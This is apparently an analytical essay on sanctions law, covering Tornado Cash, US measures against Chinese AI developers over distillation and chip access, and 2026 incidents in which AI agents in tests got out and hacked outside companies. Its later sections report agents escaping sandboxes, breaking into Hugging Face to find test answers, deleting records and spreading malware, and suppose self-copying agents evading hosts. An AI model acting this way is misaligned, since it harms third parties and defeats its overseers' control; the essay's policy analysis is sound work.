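With p at 10.6%, the wait is just under two minutes. It would reach an hour only if p fell to one block in 300. Brownworth and colleagues worry that the system depended too heavily on Titan, and Titan's withdrawal would have slowed transactions. But anyone can become a builder, and an hour's delay would not stop a money launderer.

Proposers did not change their policies. The two largest, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never accepted them. Blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23% less in fees, and Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) infers that the large proposers accepted them on principle. This may be right, but a block with below-average fees can still be the best offer available at the time, so a proposer who cared only about money might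 have accepted it too.

### Why the appeals court ruled against the Treasury

Six users challenged the listing with funding from the exchange Coinbase. They lost in the district court, but on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour.

The cyber sanctions order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Treasury therefore had to show that the pool contracts were property, that a foreign country or national was involved, and that this party had an interest in the contracts. The users disputed all three points. The court decided only the first, since the Treasury could not win without it.

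Judge Don Willett began with the ordinary meaning of "property", which the law does not define. In earlier Supreme Court decisions and dictionaries from the 1970s, it means something a person can own. An owner can normally control a thing and keep others away from it. Nobody could do either with the pool contracts after the 2020 ceremony, so in Willett's view they were not property. The court also noted that the listing did not prevent North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

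The Treasury relied on its own regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". The court answered that everything in the definition was still something a person could own, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services anyway:

- **Contracts.** The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers a deal to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. A contract needs at least two parties, and a user who deposits money in a pool deals only with code.
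- **Services.** A service involves human effort, while the pools run without any. Willett called them a tool for providing a service, and one that works only when a user prompts it.

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. The court found that the fees came from the changeable register of relayers, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner received them.

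The reasoning is convincing as a reading of an old law, and Willett accepted that it had "real-world downsides". But it gives developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that code with an upgrade mechanism may still be open to sanctions, so a developer who can fix or stop a program may face more legal risk than one who can't.

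The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could list, or whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts. The ruling did not protect the parts of the software that could be changed. It also remained illegal for Americans to handle the Lazarus Group's money, because the stolen coins in a pool are still property and the group was already on the sanctions list.

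Congress could amend the law to cover code that nobody owns. The Treasury could then reinstate its ban on Americans using the pools, but foreigners outside its reach could keep using them.

### The delisting and the prosecutions

After losing the appeal, the Treasury argued against cancelling the whole listing. According to the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for this kind of software, the Treasury said that cancelling it would harm national security and that the court had left the status of the changeable contracts open. But the law firm Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list entirely on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues". Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) notes that it did this instead of appealing further. The court had not ordered the Treasury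 to delist the changeable contracts, so the full delisting was at least partly a policy choice.

The criminal cases against the developers continued. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering. The judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that deposits came from crime, according to Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. Pertsev appealed, and lawyers were still debating the appeal at a Dutch industry event in 2026.

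In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million. Jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Storm will be retried on those two charges on 26 April 2027, unless the judge grants a pending request for acquittal.

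These cases show that prosecutors can pursue people over software even when the Treasury cannot block it. The charges depend on what the developers knew and did, so the pools' lack of an owner is not a complete defence. But the jury's disagreement suggests that it is hard to hold a developer responsible for what strangers do with a program.

### An AI agent with a wallet or a rented server

The listing reduced Tornado Cash's use because website operators, exchanges and many users complied with it. The pools kept working for everyone else. A listing can therefore affect people and firms that fund, host or profit from autonomous software, but it does not stop the software itself. Those who profit may include respectable firms. Court documents cited by The Block show that Chainalysis, which helped build the case against Storm, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022.

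An AI agent that holds cryptocurrency would raise some of the same problems. It could keep making payments after its operator had lost control of it, and a sanctions notice would not deter it. An agent that can plan might also use the published list to avoid blocked addresses, whereas the Tornado Cash pools stayed at the same addresses throughout.

But the coins in an AI agent's wallet would be property, unlike the pool contracts. An agent has no legal personality, so the coins would belong to someone else, such as its operator or the victim of a theft. If a listed foreign operator owned them, the Treasury could block them under existing law, and issuers could freeze any stablecoins among them. If the owner were unknown, the Treasury might struggle to show that a foreigner had an interest in the coins.

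An agent on a rented server is easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Ethereum's computers keep the pools available without anyone paying rent, and users pay for each transaction. A server, like Willett's vending machine, has an owner who can unplug it and probably will if the rent stops. Sanctioning a hosting company that knowingly keeps such agents running could deprive them of computing power, provided they cannot move to another host. Builders with about a tenth of the blocks were enough to keep Tornado Cash transactions moving, and an agent that could copy itself might need only one host willing to ignore the sanctions.

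## Sanctioning AI companies

Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, an AI company depends on bank accounts, investors and a steady supply of chips, and a government can cut off its access to all three. In 2026 the United States threatened to sanction Chinese developers of leading AI models and restricted their access to computing power, but the only developer whose assets it is known to have frozen that year was a small startup. Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have put a company on a sanctions list for how it built an AI model.

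Some Chinese AI companies were already under American export restrictions. In 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime and Megvii, which make facial recognition software, on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, saying the company's research was helping to modernise China's military. Those listings concerned what the technology was used for, whereas the 2026 accusations were mostly about how companies had obtained it.

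### A stalled blacklist and a threat

In 2025 a committee of US government departments approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said the Trump administration held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. As with Salt Typhoon, the US government put relations with China ahead of acting on its officials' accusations.

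The pressure grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that the model matched the most advanced ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine such models for stolen intellectual property. He said that if foreign developers were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft".

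Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, then accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The United States bars the sale of GB300 chips to Chinese companies.

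The chip accusation fits export control law, but distillation is harder to fit into sanctions law. Distillation breaks the terms of service of American AI companies, which is normally a contract dispute. PAIPA, the law on stolen trade secrets, requires the theft of something secret, and an answer that Anthropic sells to any paying customer hardly qualifies. A developer that tricks a model into revealing information its owner hides from customers is more exposed to sanctions under PAIPA. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI's accusation is closer to trade secret theft than Anthropic's, despite the number of exchanges Anthropic reported.

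On 27 July China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if the United States acted. China had already retaliated that summer after Washington expanded a different list, which names Chinese military companies. China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, including two rare earth producers, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

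### The October sanctions, step by step

On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese organisations under PAIPA for their connection with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the evidence from Ding's trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages about Google's AI technology to a personal account. In 2023, while still at Google, he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to a personal computer.

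A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to the Associated Press report in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. The sanctions do not depend on that appeal, because PAIPA requires only a significant theft, whereas economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The dates of the theft matter more, because the State Department accused Zhisuan of engaging in or benefiting from theft on or after 5 January 2023, the day PAIPA became law. About eight months of Ding's uploads happened before then, so only the later uploads and the December download can count.

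Funding linked Zhisuan to the other four targets. Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that trains and funds startups, and claimed experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The United States listed MiraclePlus, two funds it manages and a company the older fund wholly owns.

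The case against the investors is weaker than the case against Zhisuan. PAIPA covers anyone who gave significant support to a theft they should have known about, and an investor who hears a founder offer to replicate Google's systems has good reason to ask how. But Ding had finished the uploads by April 2023 and applied to MiraclePlus only after founding Zhisuan, so the investors' money may have supported his use of the secrets more than the theft itself.

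OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) gives the same five penalties from the PAIPA menu for both funds and for the company that the older one owns:

- a freeze on property and a ban on all dealings, except importing goods;
- a limit of $10 million a year on loans from American financial institutions, with some exceptions;
- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction;
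- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

The five sanctions are the legal minimum, and the first, a ban on all dealings with a targeted fund, has most of the effect. It already rules out a $9 million loan, so the loan limit adds almost nothing. The government did not use the Entity List for these three targets, which makes sense because investors seldom need to buy controlled technology.

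OFAC put the five organisations on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List. Despite its name, a target on this list can still have its property blocked. A bank that checked only the SDN List would miss the five organisations.

OFAC also issued two general licences, which permit certain transactions without an individual application. General Licence 1 carries over permissions from the cyber sanctions regulations, such as those for some legal services. General Licence 2 gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down existing business with some of the blocked organisations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). An American who had invested in one of the funds would therefore have three months to end the investment.

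China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and again promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

The sanctions came 34 months after Ding's last known download, too late to keep the secrets out of China. They may have more effect on other investors. A venture firm that raises money abroad has more to lose from sanctions than a startup with no American customers, and it can protect itself by asking founders where their technology came from. It is too early to tell whether Chinese investors have started asking.

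### Moonshot still appears to be unlisted

The United States does not appear to have listed Moonshot after the July accusations. In October the government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, according to a ChinaTechNews headline, but such an order does not stop private companies from using DeepSeek's models.

On 25 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List over suspected chip smuggling. Six are affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. The seventh is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which itself develops AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Officials will normally refuse licences to supply any of the seven.

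Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the government cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. This is a far lower standard than in Zhisuan's case, where a jury had already convicted the founder. If officials believe Kratsios's claim about the chips in Thailand, they probably have enough to put Moonshot on the Entity List. They may be delaying more to avoid a confrontation with China, as in DeepSeek's case, than because they lack legal grounds.

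### Money, technology, computing and models

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, but a Chinese developer that can't import Nvidia chips may still rent them in another country. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give companies based in China "significant" computing power. The rule applies worldwide. It also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and companies based in other countries under a US arms embargo.

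The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with about 758 H100s, or far fewer of the newest chips, before the licence requirement applies. Leading developers train their models on many thousands of chips.

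A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of 20 sites, but the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a single unit. Unconnected sites would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly. The sites could still run a finished model for customers.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they may lose access to American chips in future, so even data centres in Europe have a strong reason to comply.

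BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury's role suggests that the government now treats chip controls and financial sanctions as parts of one policy.

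A fourth option is for American AI companies to act themselves, by closing suspicious accounts and making their models' answers less useful for distillation. They can do this without evidence that would satisfy a court.

| Lever | What it cuts off | Who has to act | How a developer can adapt | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List or similar asset freeze | Money under US jurisdiction and dealings with Americans | Banks, investors, customers and suppliers | Use Chinese banks and investors | Zhisuan and its investors; only a threat against larger developers |
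| Entity List | Controlled US goods, software and technology | Exporters and resellers | Rent chips abroad, smuggle them or buy Chinese ones | DeepSeek's listing on hold; an Alibaba subsidiary listed |
| November chip rule | Large amounts of rented computing abroad | Chip suppliers and data centres | Use smaller sites or Chinese chips | All companies based in China |
| Limits on access to US models | Answers to train on | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Switch to another company's models | Moonshot and Z.ai, among others |

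An asset freeze is the broadest of the four on paper, because a ban on dealings also stops Americans from selling the company chips, cloud computing or access to their models. But its effect depends on how much the company relies on Americans. A developer with Chinese investors and customers might lose little money from an SDN listing and still struggle to train its next model without foreign chips. The chip rule applies to every company based in China, so no one has to prove what a particular company did. But it gives developers no reason to behave well, because one that has never distilled anything faces the same restriction as Moonshot.

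### Delays so far and delays forecast

On 26 November Reuters reported that the restrictions were slowing Chinese developers. Its report, carried in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. It mixes things that had already happened with predictions:

| Reported effect | Status | Cause given |
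|---|---|---|
| Z.ai had not released its GLM-5.5 model, planned for November | Had happened | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| Safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and it had begun distilling Google and Meta models | Had happened, according to one source | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Forecast | The chip rule |
| Moonshot's gap between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing | The chip rule |

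Everything in the table that had already happened was due at least partly to the American companies' own safeguards. The chip rule was only a week old and existing customers still had most of the 90 days left, so the rule had hardly had time to delay a model. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, which may be an early sign of the rule's effect. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But the fall is small, and prices can drop for other reasons, such as new chips coming onto the market.

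Even the observed delays are weak evidence. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, and a project that large can easily run a month late without outside interference. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, customers may hardly notice the delay.

Moonshot's forecast of a year or more assumes the worst case, in which it loses all its overseas computing. The rule still allows smaller amounts and licensed services. According to Constantin, Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so it has had more reason than Moonshot to prepare. The technology levers slow a company down at first but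 give it a reason to stop buying American products, which is probably their main long-term drawback.

### What happens to a model people have already downloaded

If a company in Denver had downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K3 and was running it on its own servers, the model would keep working even if the Treasury put Moonshot on the SDN List. Neither Moonshot nor the Treasury could recall that copy or switch it off.

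Once Moonshot was listed, the Denver company could no longer pay it for support, hire it to adapt the model or buy access to a version on Moonshot's servers. An American website that hosts models for download might have to close Moonshot's account, because running the account could count as a service to a blocked company. Copies of the model uploaded by other users might stay online.

It is less certain whether Americans could still download the model. The cyber sanctions order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president ban the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they temporarily blocked the government's restrictions on TikTok.

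The exemption arguably covers open weights, because they are a file of numbers that the developer has published for anyone to copy, much like a book or a CD-ROM. One could also argue that weights are more like a machine than a film, because people use them to perform tasks. OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its regulations generally limit the exemption to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, so paying a listed developer to create a new model would remain illegal. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify.

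An Entity List entry would be less of a problem for users, because it restricts what people send to a company, not what they receive from it. Z.ai has continued to publish models that Americans can download since it was listed. The November chip rule also removed a category of export controls on AI model weights that dated from January 2025. This makes little difference to someone downloading a Chinese model, because the category did not cover published weights.

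Legal doubt could still reduce use. Many users left Tornado Cash after its listing even though the pools kept working. A large company with cautious lawyers might drop Kimi K3 for the same reason, but a small company, or one outside the United States, would have less reason to. A listing therefore has more influence over a developer's next model than over one it has already released. It could also encourage more open releases, since a developer that can't sell access to Americans loses less revenue by giving its model away.

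### Objections from China and from American startups

China's commerce ministry argues that the accusations have no factual or legal basis and amount to "AI hegemony". According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry says Chinese models came out at about the same time as the leading American ones, which suggests that Chinese companies did not copy them. It also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, so punishing only Chinese companies is a double standard.

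The argument about timing is weak, because a developer can build most of a model independently and use distillation near the end of training. The double standard argument is better but incomplete. Distillation is a common technique, and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms is different, and many Chinese open-weight models have licences that allow distillation. China's complaint about the evidence is stronger. Anthropic's 23 million exchanges suggest heavy use of its models, but they do not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from that use.

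According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, arguing that this would make American companies less competitive. The ministry has an interest in publicising the appeal, but the concern is plausible because these models cost much less to use than the leading American ones. Nvidia's chief executive has also argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, though Nvidia would benefit from selling more chips to China. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese models, since these cheap alternatives take customers from them.

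The startups' objection applies most strongly to a ban on the models themselves. Axios reported in July that the administration was considering one, although officials later distanced themselves from the report. Listing the developer would do less harm to startups that run the models on their own servers, but they could still worry about breaking the law. OFAC could remove most of that worry with a general licence that lets Americans keep using and sharing weights the developer has already published, while keeping the ban on paying the developer.

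## Using sanctions after an AI agent outbreak

In 2026 four American AI companies acknowledged that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The damage was limited, but in each case a developer had lost control of its agents. The incidents are therefore useful for checking whether sanctions laws written for hackers would also fit an outbreak that nobody intended.

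### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the open internet, but they found a way out. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The Decoder reports that they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that outside investigators found around 700 agents took part. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents also got into four accounts on other services.

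Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

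OpenAI could have noticed earlier, because in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

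OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environments, all built by the same outside firm, were connected to it by mistake. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after more study it withdrew that explanation and called the models' behaviour reckless.

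Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. The firm running the tests told Google in late July, but Google did not announce the break-ins at the time, and the public learned of them from the press in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

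A configuration error is arguably the more careless way to lose control of an agent, because a check could have found it. But OpenAI had already seen its agents get out once.

### How American officials responded

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and stop running this kind of test until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They thought the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena to find out whether it had broken Alabama's.

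A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down an out-of-control model, and require developers to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

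A kill switch would have done little to help Hugging Face, because an order to shut down a model is useful only once somebody knows which model to shut down. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped them, but during the break-in neither OpenAI nor the government knew that the agents were responsible.

Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Criminal law is also a poor fit. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the main American computer crime statute requires the accused to have acted knowingly or intentionally. This is hard to prove when an agent does something its operator neither expected nor authorised, but easier if the operator ignored warnings or deliberately avoided finding out what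 its agents were doing. Slabe therefore proposes a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm, with a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions.

A new California law stops developers and users of AI from escaping liability in civil cases merely because the system acted by itself. How careful they must have been is still disputed. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its agents cause, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that American courts will probably not impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful.

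None of these measures involves a sanctions list. The attorneys general warned OpenAI of "spoliation sanctions", but these are court penalties for destroying evidence. No government proposal to list any of the four developers appears in the main press and company accounts of the incidents, although officials may have discussed the idea in private.

### Would the Hugging Face breach meet the legal tests?

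Sanctions law might apply to a developer where criminal law cannot, because the EU, US and UK sanctions rules mostly do not require intent. All three cover unauthorised access, and Hugging Face had clearly not authorised the access. The other tests give different results.

**United States.** The Treasury cannot list OpenAI, because a June 2025 amendment limited its cyber sanctions order to foreign persons. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found no earlier case of cyber sanctions on a domestic person, so the amendment mostly wrote existing practice into the order. The breach probably also falls outside the order because the activity must come substantially from abroad, and this attack, as far as is known, began on an American company's own systems. The same obstacles apply to Anthropic, Meta and Google.

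**European Union.** The text of the EU rules settles two points. An attack from outside the EU qualifies, and the articles do not require intent. Everything else is inference:

- *Threat to the EU.* Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure which countries the affected servers were in. OpenAI mentions four regions. Even if some servers were in Europe, a website for sharing AI models is not an obvious example of critical infrastructure or an essential service. The Council of the EU can also respond to attacks on other countries when its foreign policy objectives require it, but it is hard to name an objective that a listing of OpenAI would serve.
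- *Significant effect.* The agents took limited data and did not interrupt any essential service, so the actual effect was probably too small. The Council could argue that agents with that much access might have done far more. This would stretch the rule on attempts, because the agents were looking for test answers and there is no sign that they were attempting anything worse.
- *Responsibility.* OpenAI built the agents, ran them and told them to hack something, which makes it easier to call the company responsible than a firm that merely rented out a server. But it had told them to attack test systems, and the preamble recommends focusing on wilful attacks. The missed warnings might support a case based on omission. They concerned agents reaching the internet, however, and the Council would want proof that OpenAI knew they were likely to attack outsiders.

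As written, the British sanctions rules fit this case best. They do not require a foreign origin or a significant effect, and they cover unintended economic loss. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, so it clearly lost money. The foreign secretary would also need reasonable grounds to suspect that OpenAI was "involved". A court might well accept that a company is involved in what its own agents do, but none has ruled on this.

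Britain is still very unlikely to sanction OpenAI. Doing so would stop people in Britain from paying for ChatGPT and start a serious dispute with the US government, and the victim of the break-in has already settled the matter amicably. The wide wording of the British rules matters more for a future outbreak that does real damage.

### Four hypothetical outbreaks

The table below sets out one way of using sanctions in four harder cases. All four are invented.

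| | Careless company in an allied state | Group abroad using a modified open-weight model | State that refuses to shut down hosts | State that released the agents on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence needed** | Server logs, ignored warnings and a refusal to cooperate | Payments, accounts and instructions linking people to the agents | Active servers, proof that the state knew, and a missed deadline | Orders, choice of victims and control over the agents |
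| **Target** | The company | The operators, their launderers and any host that helps them knowingly | The hosting company, then officials who protect it | The unit, its commanders and its suppliers |
| **Authority** | EU or UK cyber rules; the US order if the company is foreign | EU, UK or US cyber rules | Cyber rules for the host; a country sanctions regime for officials | Cyber rules and a country sanctions regime |
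| **Measure** | Asset freeze, announced but delayed | Immediate asset freeze and ban on dealings | Asset freeze and ban on supplying the host | Asset freezes, export controls and wider economic measures |
| **Demand** | Stop the agents, hand over logs and accept an audit | Give up control of the agents and identify infected systems | Disconnect named servers and preserve their contents | Stop the agents and explain how to remove them |
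| **Lift when** | An auditor confirms the repairs | The operators surrender and the agents stay inactive | Scans find no activity for 30 days | The agents are gone and a year passes without another release |

#### A careless company in an allied state

Suppose a Canadian developer's agents escape from a test and disable the appointment systems of 40 Belgian and Dutch hospitals for three days. The developer's staff had seen the agents leave the test environment two weeks earlier but carried on with their work. The attack would easily meet the EU's threshold of a "significant effect", so the EU's main problem would be showing that the company was responsible.

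The developer has the best evidence. A Canadian court or regulator can order the developer to hand it over, and the hospitals can sue for damages, so the EU has little need for sanctions while Canada and the developer cooperate. An asset freeze would also forbid European customers from paying the developer, so a hospital that uses its models to read X-rays could lose that service.

Sanctions make sense here only if the company refuses to stop the agents or hand over its logs. Even then, the EU should announce the freeze a few days ahead to give the company time to comply, because it can meet the demand and has a strong reason to.

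The US Treasury could list this Canadian company if the outbreak also threatened American interests, but it could not list an American company for the same conduct. Canada could reasonably call that a double standard.

#### A group running a modified open-weight model

Suppose five people abroad remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and send out agents to steal cryptocurrency. The agents spread further than planned and halt work at a large port. This is legally the easiest of the four cases because, as with NotPetya, somebody released the code on purpose.

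Identifying the people is harder. Investigators may recognise the model, but anyone can download it, so recognising it does little to identify who ran it. They would need the accounts used to rent the servers, the wallets used to pay for them and, ideally, a seized machine with the group's instructions on it. Listing the group would then work much as it does against a ransomware gang, except that agents that already had servers and funds would keep operating.

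Sanctioning the developer that published the model, as some politicians would want, would usually be a mistake, because the developer gave these five people only what it gave everyone else. It could also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face was analysing the July break-in, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Z.ai had been on the SDN List, a cautious American company might have hesitated to use the model.

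The United States now has a more direct option than sanctions. An August 2026 presidential memorandum created a government-controlled programme in which private companies may hack foreign cybercrime groups. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the memorandum treats a group as a legitimate target unless intelligence agencies can show that it is connected to a foreign government. Hacking might delete the agents, which sanctions cannot do. But if the group turned out to be working for a government, hacking it would be a much more dangerous mistake than freezing its accounts.

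#### A state that refuses to shut down hosts

Suppose agents are running on 300 rented servers in one country and keep attacking clinics in others. The host country's government receives a list of the servers and does nothing.

Inaction alone is weak evidence of refusal, since a small country may lack the staff or legal powers to act within days. Other governments should offer technical help along with the list. If the country turns down the help and lets the deadline pass, that is much stronger evidence that it is refusing to act.

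The hosting company is the natural first target because it has customers to lose. It also knows about the attacks and can stop them, so the EU and UK wording on omissions fits it well. The case against an official who protects the company is less certain, because nobody has tested whether failing to order a shutdown counts as facilitating an attack. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used to violate other states' rights, but governments disagree about how this rule applies to computers. The EU could sanction the host without settling that disagreement.

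Coercion is most likely to work here because the demand is narrow, the host can meet it in an afternoon, and outsiders can check the result by scanning the servers. But an agent that can copy itself may move to another country within hours, while the EU has usually taken months or years to sanction anyone. Governments would therefore have to agree on the criteria and draft the legal acts before an outbreak. Even then, the sanctions might do more to persuade the next host to cooperate than to contain these agents.

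#### A state that released the agents on purpose

Suppose a military agency releases AI agents to attack a neighbouring country's power companies, and the agents spread to several other countries. The agency says they escaped from a test.

Before 2026 few people would have believed an agency that said it had lost control of its AI agents by accident. Now the agency can point to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. To disprove its claim, investigators would need instructions that name the victims, or messages showing that the agency kept directing the agents after the release. Whether the agency's government shares its logs is also evidence, since a government that lost control by accident has good reason to share them. A refusal proves less, because even an innocent agency would want to protect its secrets.

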